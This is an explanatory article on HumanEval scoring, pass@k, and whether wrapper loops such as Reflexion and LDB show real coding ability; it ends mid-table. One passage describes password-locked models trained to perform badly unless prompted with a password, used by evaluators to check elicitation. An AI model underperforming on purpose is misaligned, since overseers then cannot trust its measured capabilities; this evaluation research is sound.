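# Do Multi-Step Wrappers Make Language Models Better at Coding? HumanEval Gains and Fair Baselines

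## How a HumanEval score is produced and what a wrapper changes

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 alongside Codex, a GPT model it had fine-tuned on public GitHub code. For each problem, the model receives a description of a function and writes the function. A script then runs the code against tests, and the score is the percentage of problems on which every test passes.

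A language model can write the code for a HumanEval problem in one go, or it can work inside software that calls it several times, runs its drafts and returns the errors. Papers call such software a scaffold, a harness, an agent or a wrapper; this section uses "wrapper" for all of them. Developers of wrappers have reported large gains on HumanEval over the same model working alone. Such a gain could mean that the system has become better at programming or only that it had more tries, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how the score is produced.

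### The problems and their tests

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the HumanEval problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing puzzle collections. For example, more than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each HumanEval problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a description in English, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests.

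Earlier researchers often graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on BLEU, a common measure of text similarity, than working ones. Running the code avoids this problem, since programs that look quite different can do the same thing.

One of the problems asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The description includes three examples: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0. The examples show where counting starts, which the wording leaves open. Python counts from zero, so the even positions of the first list hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. If counting started at one, those positions would hold 8 and 1, and the answer would be 1.

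Examples like these are the visible tests. The model reads them in the prompt, and a wrapper can run a draft against them. The hidden tests decide the score, and neither the model nor the wrapper should have access to them before the final answer. A solution must pass every hidden test to count as correct.

Even without a wrapper, evaluation code processes a model's output before testing it. In the original set-up, Codex continued the text of the prompt, and the evaluation code cut its output off where a new function or class began. It then ran the result in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a harmful program can do no damage. Current chat models tend to surround code with other text, so the evaluation code has to extract the program first. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models under 27 combinations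 of output format, persona and urgency. When the answers came as JSON, a structured data format, a mishandled line-break character pushed pass rates close to zero until the researchers corrected for it. Prompt wording also mattered. For GPT-4o-mini, combining a JSON format, an expert persona and a mildly urgent tone lowered the pass rate by 12.2 percentage points more than their separate effects would predict. An unwrapped model's score therefore depends on the prompt and the extraction script as well as the model, and a careless baseline can make any wrapper look good.

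### From samples to pass@k

Language models choose each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one draw and an incorrect one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. For the odd-numbers problem, Chen and colleagues put the chance that a single draw from the largest Codex model would pass at 0.17. The chance was 0.9 for an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005 for a harder one, undoing a scheme that shuffles a string in groups of three characters.

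The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently drawn programs passes all the hidden tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs and look, but the answer then jumps about from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

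averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible k-program selections that contain only failures, and one minus that share is the portion containing at least one success.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the fraction of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten and 21 ways to choose five out of the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The same model scores 30% or 92% on this problem, depending on whether it gets one try or five.

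The formula from Chen and colleagues gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. If each program passes with probability p, all k programs in any given selection fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The formula averages over every selection, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues showed that substituting the observed success rate for p instead underestimates pass@k on average. With the observed rate of 0.30, that method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832.

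That last expression also shows why extra draws raise a score so much. The three problems above have chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 of being solved in a single draw, so one draw on each solves 36% of them on average. With a hundred independent draws on each from the same model, the first two are practically certain to be solved and the third has a 39% chance, which raises the average to about 80%.

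Published results show the same pattern. In the paper that introduced HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 70.2% according to the abstract and 72.3% according to the results table. Sampling alone therefore more than doubled the score, without a repair loop.

Pass@100 assumes that someone can pick a correct program out of the hundred. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues describe this as selection by an oracle that knows the hidden tests in advance, which a person using the model doesn't have. Their results for Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, indicate how much selection matters. One sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Drawing 100 samples and submitting the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and using the hidden tests to choose solved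 77.5%. Much of what a wrapper does is an attempt to move from the single-sample score towards the oracle score without looking at the hidden tests.

### A write-test-correct loop, step by step

Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared six arrangements of this kind on all 164 problems. The simplest arrangement with a loop has the model write a first program, the seed program, and runs it on the visible tests. If the program passes them all, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the model has up to ten rounds to repair it. If the seed program for the odd-numbers problem counts positions from one, a run might go as follows.

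| Step | What happens | Model call | Information that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model writes the seed program | First | The description and its three examples |
| Check | The wrapper runs the program on the examples and gets 1, 6 and 334 instead of 12, 9 and 0 | None | The program's actual outputs |
| Diagnose | The model reads the program with its wrong outputs and points to the faulty line | Second | The outputs, now part of the prompt |
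| Repair | The model rewrites the program to count from zero | Third | The diagnosis |
| Check again | The wrapper gets 12, 9 and 0, and stops | None | The fact that all three examples pass |
| Submit | The evaluation script runs the hidden tests on the final program | None | Nothing goes back to the wrapper |

The loop adds nothing to the problem statement, since the examples were in the prompt from the start. It adds the result of running the code, which a single model call cannot supply and which determines whether to stop or continue. In Ashrafi's version, the wrapper splits the program into blocks, records the value of each variable after each block, and prompts the model to judge every block before requesting a rewrite. Each round takes two model calls, so ten rounds plus the seed program take 21. Most problems need far fewer because the repair steps start only when a visible test fails.

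A wrapper could also use resampling, which, unlike self-repair, skips the diagnosis and draws a new program after each failure. At Codex's success rate of 0.17 on the odd-numbers problem, resampling would take about six draws on average to reach a correct solution.

Passing the visible tests does not make a program right. Imagine a draft that checks whether the first number in the list is odd and, if it is, adds up everything in the even positions. It returns 12, 9 and 0 on the three examples, and the loop stops and submits it. On the list 5, 8, 4, 1 it returns 9, where the right answer is 5. Such a program is a false positive of the visible tests, and the score will only reflect the error if some hidden test happens to probe it. (Hidden tests can be too thin as well, which causes trouble of its own.)

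Three examples are few, so many wrappers ask the model to write more tests. This takes another call, and unlike the visible tests, the new ones can be wrong, because the model also has to supply the expected answers. A model that counts positions from one would write a test with 16 as the expected answer for 2, 7, 4, 9, when the right answer is 0. That test would reject correct programs and accept ones that share the mistake.

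Papers differ in which tests the loop uses, and the choice matters a good deal. *ExecuGraph* (2026), a system in which several model roles cooperate, could fall back on model-written tests, but on HumanEval its loop always ran the tests that ship with the benchmark, which are ordinarily hidden. A loop that can run the hidden tests can detect when it has succeeded, so its score is closer to pass@k than to the score for a single answer produced without them. Even so, the reported gain was small, from 54.7% in one shot to 57.8% with the full loop, a difference of two problems out of the 64 sampled.

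### What the "1" in pass@1 counts

After drafting and checking, a wrapper submits one program, and the hidden tests run on it once, so papers report the result as pass@1. The label is defensible if the "1" counts submissions. In the Codex paper, though, one submission also meant one sample. A reader who assumes the same here will mistake a system that wrote eleven programs for one that wrote a single, correct program.

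Chen and colleagues had already used a separate label for scores like these. On APPS, a collection of harder contest-style problems with three examples in each description, they generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and computed pass@1 on the rest. They called the result "filtered" pass@1 and reported it alongside the "raw" score. On the introductory problems, raw pass@1 was 4.14% and filtered pass@1 was 22.78%, higher even than raw pass@100, at 20.20%. The filtering was in effect a crude wrapper, and readers could tell from the label that the score depended on 1,000 drafts per problem. Ashrafi's scores, like those in many papers on wrappers, are called pass@1 without any qualifier.

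Even for a model without a wrapper, the term covers two procedures. Some researchers average over many random draws. Others, including Jadhav and colleagues, set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, and score the single program it produces.

With coding agents, a single attempt under pass@1 can include even more work. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases from scratch, defines pass@1 as the fraction of tasks that a single run of the agent fully solves. One run may last four hours and take 1,000 turns. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 45.2%, averaging 98 turns and 157,000 output tokens per attempt.

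The estimator still works for such systems if n counts complete runs. Drafts within a run can't be counted as separate samples, because the formula assumes independent draws and each draft depends on the failure of the one before. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic error in evaluation code for agents, which used the number of unit tests in one submission as n. In two artificial cases built to show the effect, a submission that passed 4 of its 10 tests got a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passed 2 of 5 got 1.000, although neither had solved its task.

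### HumanEval in 2026

In *Code generation with agents*, a Stanford lecture from early 2026, Payne calls HumanEval almost fully saturated and trivial for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. High scores no longer require a frontier model. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model running on local hardware solved about 96% of the 164 problems with one direct call each, so a wrapper could have solved at most about six more problems, a gain of about four percentage points.

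The score could still drop a long way, however. In the same experiments, a pipeline of several model roles scored 56.0% when the roles exchanged messages in JSON and 81.7% when they used plain text. A second call that revised every first draft, even correct ones, lowered the score from 95.1% to 66.5%. A gated version of the revision step left it at 95.1%.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found a similar result on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with the same problems and several hundred tests for each. On the two models that did best with a single call, almost every multi-call technique lowered pass@1, in one case by 9.94 points. Most of these techniques aim at readable, fast or secure code, so some loss of correctness is not very surprising. Kadam also considers HumanEval+ likely to be contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions are in training data.

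Researchers still use HumanEval for practical reasons. Its solutions are a few lines long, so drawing many independent samples takes little compute. Ashrafi chose it because its problems, tests and running conditions are fixed, which suits a controlled comparison of wrappers. That study also used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which still had some room to improve on the benchmark. Across the six arrangements and both models, pass@1 ranged from 84.15% (138 problems solved) to 92.07% (151 problems).

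Thirteen problems is a fairly narrow margin. Ashrafi had tested the same six arrangements on the same model versions in an earlier study, also at temperature zero, and some scores differed by as much as seven points between the two studies. The code that extracts programs from the model's answers had changed, and OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero. Ashrafi could not say which of these caused the differences.

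## What "real capability" can mean for a wrapped model

Suppose a wrapper raises a model's HumanEval score by fifteen points, far more than chance would explain. A reader might conclude that the model is a better programmer than people thought, that the wrapper is worth buying, or that the wrapped model will also do better on future work. The score supports some of these claims much better than others.

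Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test's scores are evidence about what the test was designed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand in for some phenomenon, and examines the claims authors then make about that phenomenon. For HumanEval, the phenomenon is programming ability, the task is writing a short function from a description, and the metric is usually pass@1. Of the reviewed articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

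One of their recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. Side skills, such as producing a required output format, need separate checks. A wrapper makes this harder because the task and metric stay the same, but the score now reflects how well the model reaches a correct function after several rounds of feedback, which is a different skill from writing one unaided.

### Four things a score can be evidence for

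*Single-call performance* is how well the model does with one prompt. *Elicited ability* is how well the same model can do after a reasonable effort to find good prompts, tools and settings. A model is under-elicited if its measured score falls well short of this. *System performance* is how well the model, wrapper and tools do together. *Performance on new problems* is how well any of these results carry over to problems that were not in the model's training data or used to develop the wrapper.

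The filtering experiment in the Codex paper, which raised pass@1 on introductory APPS problems from 4.14% to 22.78%, shows how these come apart.

| Sense | What the gain of 18.64 points shows |
|---|---|
| Single-call performance | No change: an average draft still passed 4.14% of the time |
| Elicited ability | Correct programs were already among the drafts, but finding them took the visible tests |
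| System performance | A large improvement, at a cost of 1,000 drafts per problem |
| Performance on new problems | Little by itself, and the method needs problems that come with example tests |

Elicited ability is the hardest of the four to define, since "a reasonable effort" is vague. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes it more precisely, sorting tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a fixed compute budget. Tasks with a probability near zero are out of reach, tasks above some threshold are reliably solvable, and the rest are solvable, but not reliably.

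If a problem counts as reliably solvable at a probability of 0.9, one draw is not enough for the odd-numbers problem, which Codex solved in 17% of draws. With 13 draws and a perfect way to pick the right one, the probability rises to 1 − 0.83¹³, or 0.91. The string-shuffling problem, at 0.005 per draw, needs 460 draws to reach 0.9. The model's weights are the same in each case, so a claim about what a model "can do" is incomplete unless it specifies the number of draws and how the answer is chosen.

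Two systems with nearly the same score may differ greatly in how much they cost to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several wrappers around two models and found that the pass rate for a given model differed by at most 8 percentage points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

### The case that wrappers reveal ability

In an ordinary self-repair loop, the model writes every program the wrapper submits, and the wrapper only runs the code and passes back the results. Programmers also write a draft, run it, read the error and fix it, and few employers would care how often the first draft was right. On this view, limiting the model to a single call is artificial, and the wrapper lets it work in a more normal way.

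Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. For example, a pianist at a broken piano plays badly but still knows how to play. A long-standing analysis holds that someone is able to do something if they would succeed when they tried under suitable conditions. For a language model, the conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the surrounding software, so a failure under poor conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

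METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has turned a similar idea into a procedure. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. One example of a spurious failure is an agent submitting its answer without checking it, with plenty of token budget left. A wrapper that runs the visible tests before submitting fixes this failure.

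When METR classified 152 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o, it judged 78 spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. About half the failures were therefore poor evidence of the model's limits. The categories involve judgement, though, and METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

The clearest example of hidden ability is an artificial one, the "password-locked" model, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt includes a particular password. The password contains no information about programming, so the model must already have had the ability. METR suggests using such models to check an evaluation. If the elicitation is good enough, locking the model should not change its final score.

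### The case that wrappers add ability

A correct program from a wrapped model is not enough to show that the model can program. A generator of random characters cannot program, but given enough time it will write a correct solution to every HumanEval problem, and a wrapper with access to the hidden tests will detect each one. Nearly all the useful information in that system is in the tests.

Real models are far better than random generators, but wrappers still supply things that the models did not produce. Running a program reveals its actual output. A seed program from a stronger model may contain the whole solution, and a human hint can remove the one difficulty that made a problem hard. The comparison with human programmers also supports this distinction, since it would be unfair to compare two programmers when only one has a computer.

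A model can also succeed for the wrong reason. If an answer reflects an ability, it should change when the problem changes in a way that matters and stay the same otherwise. For the odd-numbers problem, asking for the odd positions instead of the even ones should change the program's logic, while renaming the function should not. A model that recites a memorised solution is likely to fail the first check. A wrapper can cause the same kind of failure. If the model simply copies a hint from the wrapper, a wrong hint will produce a wrong program, whatever the problem asks for.

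### The outside-information test

Under both arguments, the model writes the code and the wrapper supplies something. Neither establishes how much of a given gain depends on what the wrapper supplies, but an experiment often can. The experimenter lists every input that the wrapped model receives and the baseline does not, either removes each one or gives it to the baseline, and measures again. If the gain remains, the wrapper is making better use of the model, which is elicitation. If the gain disappears, the input was responsible and the gain is not evidence about the model, though the system may still be useful to anyone who will have the same input in practice.

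Extra model calls add no outside information, but they can raise a score by themselves, so the baseline needs the same number of attempts. For advice in the prompt, METR's guidelines classify a failure caused by a missing fact as spurious if adding the same text to every task's prompt would fix it, and as a real limitation if the model needs a hint specific to one task. By that standard, "Python counts positions from zero" is fair elicitation, but "in this problem, the first number is in an even position" is help with the answer.

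*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that shows what removing an input can reveal, although it concerns training rather than a wrapper. Researchers trained a small model on programming solutions written by a larger one. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when a Python interpreter checked the solutions first, and to 21.5% when it didn't. So 14 of the 30.7 points remained without the interpreter. Those 14 points still depended on the larger model's solutions, which both versions used, and a full test would have to remove those solutions too.

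In a **loop with only the model's own criticism**, the wrapper gives the model its earlier draft and a general instruction to look for mistakes. Any gain that remains after matching the number of calls counts as elicitation, provided the model decides for itself when to stop. If the experimenter instead ends the loop as soon as the program passes the hidden tests, the loop uses outside information about which drafts are correct, even though no test result appears in a prompt. A model that decides for itself may damage programs that were already correct, as happened in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*.

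**A loop with an interpreter** is a less clear-cut case. A program's output follows from its code and the rules of Python, so a perfect reasoner could work it out without running anything. Since the visible tests are already in the prompt, the interpreter adds reliable computation but no new facts about the problem. An evaluation could remove the interpreter and ask the model to trace the program itself, or let the baseline use it to resample against the same visible tests. If self-repair beats resampling with the same number of calls, the model is benefiting from reading its errors. The expected answers in hidden tests are new facts about the problem, so a loop that runs those tests, as ExecuGraph's did, has information that an ordinary user would lack.

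The test is most useful when a loop's seed programs come from a better model. Suppose a weak model solves 115 of the 164 HumanEval problems by itself. A stronger model writes seed programs that solve 148, and the weak model repairs five of the rest without breaking any that already worked. The final score is 153 problems, or 93.3%, which is 23.2 percentage points above the weak model's baseline. Scoring the seed programs directly shows that the repair loop contributed 3.0 of those points. The five repairs may be worth knowing about, but the other 33 problems gained came from the stronger model.

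A stronger model can also write the wrapper. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built wrappers for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks of questions about what people believe or want. The builders had the answers to 195 sample questions and could refine their wrappers any number of times. The best wrapper raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing the smaller model's weights.

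Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into fixed code, routing each benchmark's questions separately, and enforcing the answer format. Enforcing the format looks like elicitation, but the code is closer to outside help, since a stronger model worked out the rules and wrote them down. On one benchmark, BigToM, the best wrappers used rules that made the questions largely mechanical. The gain in system performance is large, but it would be odd to say that GPT-5.4-mini had the ability all along. Removing the code would mean removing most of the wrapper, so a more informative experiment would replace GPT-5.4-mini with a much weaker model. Any accuracy that remained would come mainly from the code. Testing the wrapper on a fifth benchmark would show whether the rules apply to anything else.

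### Reasoning models and the single-call baseline

A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In a single call, it can draft a function, trace it on the examples, find that it counted positions from one instead of zero, and start again. This is much the same loop that a wrapper imposes from outside, except that the model has to work out the program's output without running it.

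A single call is therefore no longer a natural baseline. One call may use a few hundred tokens or many thousands, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much computation the model used. A wrapper's gain also depends on the baseline's reasoning setting. A wrapper that adds planning and self-criticism may help a model a lot when reasoning is off but hardly at all when it is on, because the model then does the planning itself.

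This uncertainty affects one of the more careful recent experiments. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three wrappers on five models, using general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. Starace preregistered a plan to leave reasoning on, but turned it off for the actual runs because pilot runs showed that reasoning costs varied unpredictably between providers. This kept the comparison between wrappers consistent. However, two of the three wrappers included a separate planning step, and the results can't show how much of those two wrappers' benefit reasoning would have replaced.

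A single call can also include outside information. In Starace's set-up, web searches used the model provider's own search tool where one was available, and a provider can run such a tool before returning its answer. If a coding model's provider runs an interpreter in the same way, the "unwrapped" baseline already includes an interpreter. The list of inputs therefore has to cover the baseline as well as the wrapper.

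Checking done within the model and checking done by a wrapper may be the same skill, so the first is not necessarily more real than the second. Training has put the habit of checking into the model's weights, so it is available wherever the model is used, while the wrapper's version is available only to people who have the wrapper. This difference matters for single-call performance and much less for elicited ability.

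### Compute-equivalent gain

The outside-information test shows where a gain came from. Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to express its size. They studied improvements that people make after a model's main training, including tools, prompts, wrappers and further fine-tuning, and asked how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the improvement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, then the compute-equivalent gain is

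CEG = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues use HumanEval in one of their examples. With LATS, a wrapper that searches through a tree of candidate programs, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 did with a few solved examples in its prompt. They put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. They also estimated that LATS used about 80 times as much compute to run each problem, since it could generate five candidates at each of eight levels, with two model calls per candidate.

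A gain of 10 here compares a wrapped GPT-3.5 with an unwrapped GPT-4 on one benchmark, so it doesn't mean the wrapper makes the model ten times better. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra training tends to help across many tasks, while improvements of this kind are often narrow. The training figures for both models are also estimates made by outsiders.

The measure is also unreliable when extra training barely raises the score, because C′ then becomes enormous. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high. HumanEval has a similar problem now that many models score near the maximum. The measure can't be used when the unwrapped model can't attempt the task at all, because there is no baseline score to compare against.

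A simple wrapper can also produce a high compute-equivalent gain. On contest problems, a small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, drew a million samples per problem and outscored a version that was trained with about 100 times as much compute but drew only a thousand. Compute-equivalent gain is best read as a rough measure of a system's performance on a particular benchmark. It doesn't distinguish between gains from sampling, repair and outside information.

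### Why risk assessors and researchers want different scores

A risk assessor wants to know what somebody could get a model to do. Users will try many prompts and tools, and a thief with a copy of the weights could retrain it, so it is dangerous to rely on a low score from a low-effort set-up. Davidson and colleagues recommend evaluating dangerous capabilities with the best improvements available and treating the result as a lower bound, with a safety margin for future improvements. In an example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) suggests that the effort is sufficient if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. Even extensive experiments may not meet that standard. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single simple wrapper with large token budgets, describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

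A researcher testing a wrapper wants to know what caused the gain. The score can be well below the model's best, as long as the wrapped model and the baseline differ only in the technique under test. Some methods that suit a risk assessment would ruin this experiment. For instance, METR's guidelines allow evaluators to repair a spurious failure by hand or count the run as a success. That makes sense when the goal is to avoid underestimating a threat, although METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that it can overstate ability if evaluators misclassify failures. A researcher who did this for the wrapped model but not for the baseline would produce a gain that the wrapper didn't cause.

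It is hard to compare wrappers while keeping everything else equal. Starace's largest difference between wrappers was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. Part of the difference may also come from the tools, because the simplest wrapper had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead.

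Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their wrappers, but the results did not support this. A risk assessor therefore can't assume that a strong model will show its full ability in whatever wrapper is available. However, a more heavily engineered wrapper doesn't guarantee a higher score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose wrappers by the length of the tasks a model could complete. It found no statistically significant difference for either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. METR's wrapper for Opus 4.5 was a simple loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.

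## The gains that system builders reported

Most of the large HumanEval gains that people quote were reported by the wrappers' own developers. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of wrappers that divide the work among several model roles, found that HumanEval was the most common benchmark in that literature. It counted 29 uses, compared with 18 for MBPP, a similar collection of short Python problems. The best-known reports date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reflexion and LDB, two wrappers from that period, probably both contributed to a 2024 claim that a loop could raise GPT-3.5's score from 48.1% to 95.1%.

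### Reflexion: written advice between attempts

The usual way to make a model learn from its failures is to adjust its weights. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, left the weights alone. Their wrapper has the model write down what went wrong and puts that text in the prompt for the next attempt, which they call verbal reinforcement. On a programming problem, the loop runs like this:

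1. The model writes a first program.
2. The model writes tests from the problem description, with a sentence in English explaining each one.
3. The wrapper discards tests that are not valid Python and samples up to six of the rest.
4. The wrapper runs the program on those tests and submits it if they all pass.
5. If a test fails, the model reads the program and the test results and writes a short reflection on the mistake.
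6. The model gets its old program, the test results and the reflection, and rewrites the function. The wrapper then returns to step 4.

Before revising its code for the odd-numbers problem, the model might write a reflection noting that the program counted positions from one. For programming, the memory holds one reflection at a time, and the settings in the project's repository allow two iterations of the loop, according to the *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, which describes a later re-run.

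The result depends on the tests in step 4, which can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. Shinn and colleagues expected the model to sometimes detect a faulty test and keep its program.

They reported these results with GPT-4:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one sample | With Reflexion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems, in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 |
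| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
| Leetcode Hard, 40 contest-style problems | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 |

The paper's abstract features the first row. The third row is at least as informative, because the model, method and starting score were the same but the wrapper lowered the score. Shinn and colleagues attributed the drop to the model-written tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. So, at least in Python, the gain did not carry over to MBPP, the benchmark most similar to HumanEval. On Leetcode Hard, the score doubled because the wrapper solved three more problems.

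Reflexion also did not improve starchat-beta, a much weaker open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it. That result is an average over eight trials, reported with a standard deviation. The GPT-4 scores have no error range, so it is hard to say how much they would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

Researchers disagree about which tests Reflexion's loop used. Shinn and colleagues argued that their scores qualify as pass@1 because the model writes its own tests, and they criticised earlier systems for relying on the real tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, write that Reflexion takes its feedback from model-written tests but "triggers the repair using hidden oracle tests". If so, the hidden tests would show which programs were already correct, and the loop would leave those unchanged however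 bad the model-written tests were.

The MBPP result is some evidence against this reading. If the loop had repaired only programs that failed the hidden tests, it could not have scored below its own first drafts. The drop from 80.1% to 77.1% would then need another explanation, such as a baseline from a separate, luckier run. In the same paper's question-answering experiments, however, the loop did receive feedback from the answer key after each attempt on whether the answer was right.

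### LDB: stepping through a failed run

Human programmers often debug by pausing a program partway and inspecting its variables. In *Debug like a Human*, Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024) built LDB, a wrapper that gives a model the same kind of information. Its outer loop has the same form as the one in Ashrafi's experiments, with up to ten rounds of repair for a seed program that fails a visible test.

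The wrapper first runs the failing test and divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches or loops inside them. It records the order in which the blocks ran and the value of every variable before and after each one. It then gives the model this record and the problem description, and the model labels each block correct or incorrect and explains why. One query covers all the blocks, which saves tokens. When a loop would make the record too long for the prompt, the wrapper includes only a sample of the blocks.

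In a further query, the model rewrites the program using the labels and explanations, and the wrapper runs the visible tests again.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a function that should check that a list is in ascending order and that no number appears more than twice. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that rejected any list in which a number appeared more than once, so it would return "false" instead of "true" for 1, 2, 2, 3. The wrong output alone doesn't show which check is at fault. With the block-by-block record, the model judged the blocks that check the order correct, identified the block that counts duplicates as the faulty one, and raised the limit from one to two.

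When GPT-3.5 both wrote and debugged the programs, LDB raised its HumanEval score from 73.8% to 82.9%, a gain of 15 problems. The comparison with an earlier method, Self-Debugging, is fairly careful because Zhong and colleagues re-created it and gave both methods the same seed programs, visible tests and model settings. In Self-Debugging, the model explains its program line by line or traces it without seeing any real variable values. Self-Debugging reached 81.1%, so most of the gain was available without LDB's block-by-block record, which added three more solved problems.

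The benefit also depended on the model. LDB added 6.1 points for CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters. For the smaller StarCoder, it added 0.6 points, which is one problem.

The improvement of "up to 9.8%" in the abstract comes from another benchmark, TransCoder, where the task is to translate C++ programs into Python. There, the loop could run all the tests in the dataset. Zhong and colleagues justify this by pointing out that anyone with the original C++ program can produce such tests by running it. That seems fair for translation, but a person who asks for a new function usually has no working version to run.

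### The 95.1% in Andrew Ng's letter

In March 2024 Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued in the company's newsletter, The Batch (2024), that agent workflows might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models. He compared ordinary prompting to asking someone to write an essay from start to finish without using backspace. He cited HumanEval results in which GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0% with a single prompt, while GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop" scored up to 95.1%. Adding the loop to GPT-3.5 therefore raised its score by up to 47.0 points, compared with 18.9 points for switching to GPT-4. Ng showed the comparison again in a later slide deck, *Agents, Inference and Hardware*.

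The text of the letter does not name the system that scored 95.1%. It was probably LDB, since Zhong and colleagues report exactly that score for LDB with GPT-3.5 as the debugger, and Ng recommended LDB in a later letter, *Coding Agents Are Evolving From Novelties to Widely Useful Tools*.

If LDB is the source, GPT-3.5 did not write the programs. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether their debugger could improve the work of stronger systems, so they had GPT-3.5 debug seed programs from three sources:

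| Source of the seed programs | Score before debugging | After LDB with GPT-3.5 | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 82.9% | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 87.2% | 89.6% | 4 |
| Reflexion's published programs | 91.5% | 95.1% | 6 |

The 95.1% belongs to the last row, where the seed programs had already scored 91.5% before GPT-3.5 saw them.

GPT-4 almost certainly wrote those programs. Zhong and colleagues took them from the Reflexion repository and did not name the model. However, the only other model that Shinn and colleagues tested on HumanEval in Python was starchat-beta, which scored 26%, and *MAR* (2025), a replication of Reflexion, labels the original result as GPT-4's. The developers also warn in the *Reflexion* repository's notes that few people could afford to rerun the experiments because GPT-4 was expensive and hard to access. The seed programs scored half a point more than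 the 91.0% in the Reflexion paper. A second run may explain the difference, since an early project page, *Mastering HumanEval with Reflexion*, says the developers had repeated the trials and posted the new outputs.

The 47.0 points between the two GPT-3.5 scores in Ng's letter then break down as follows.

| Stage | HumanEval score | Added points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in Ng's letter | 48.1% | | |
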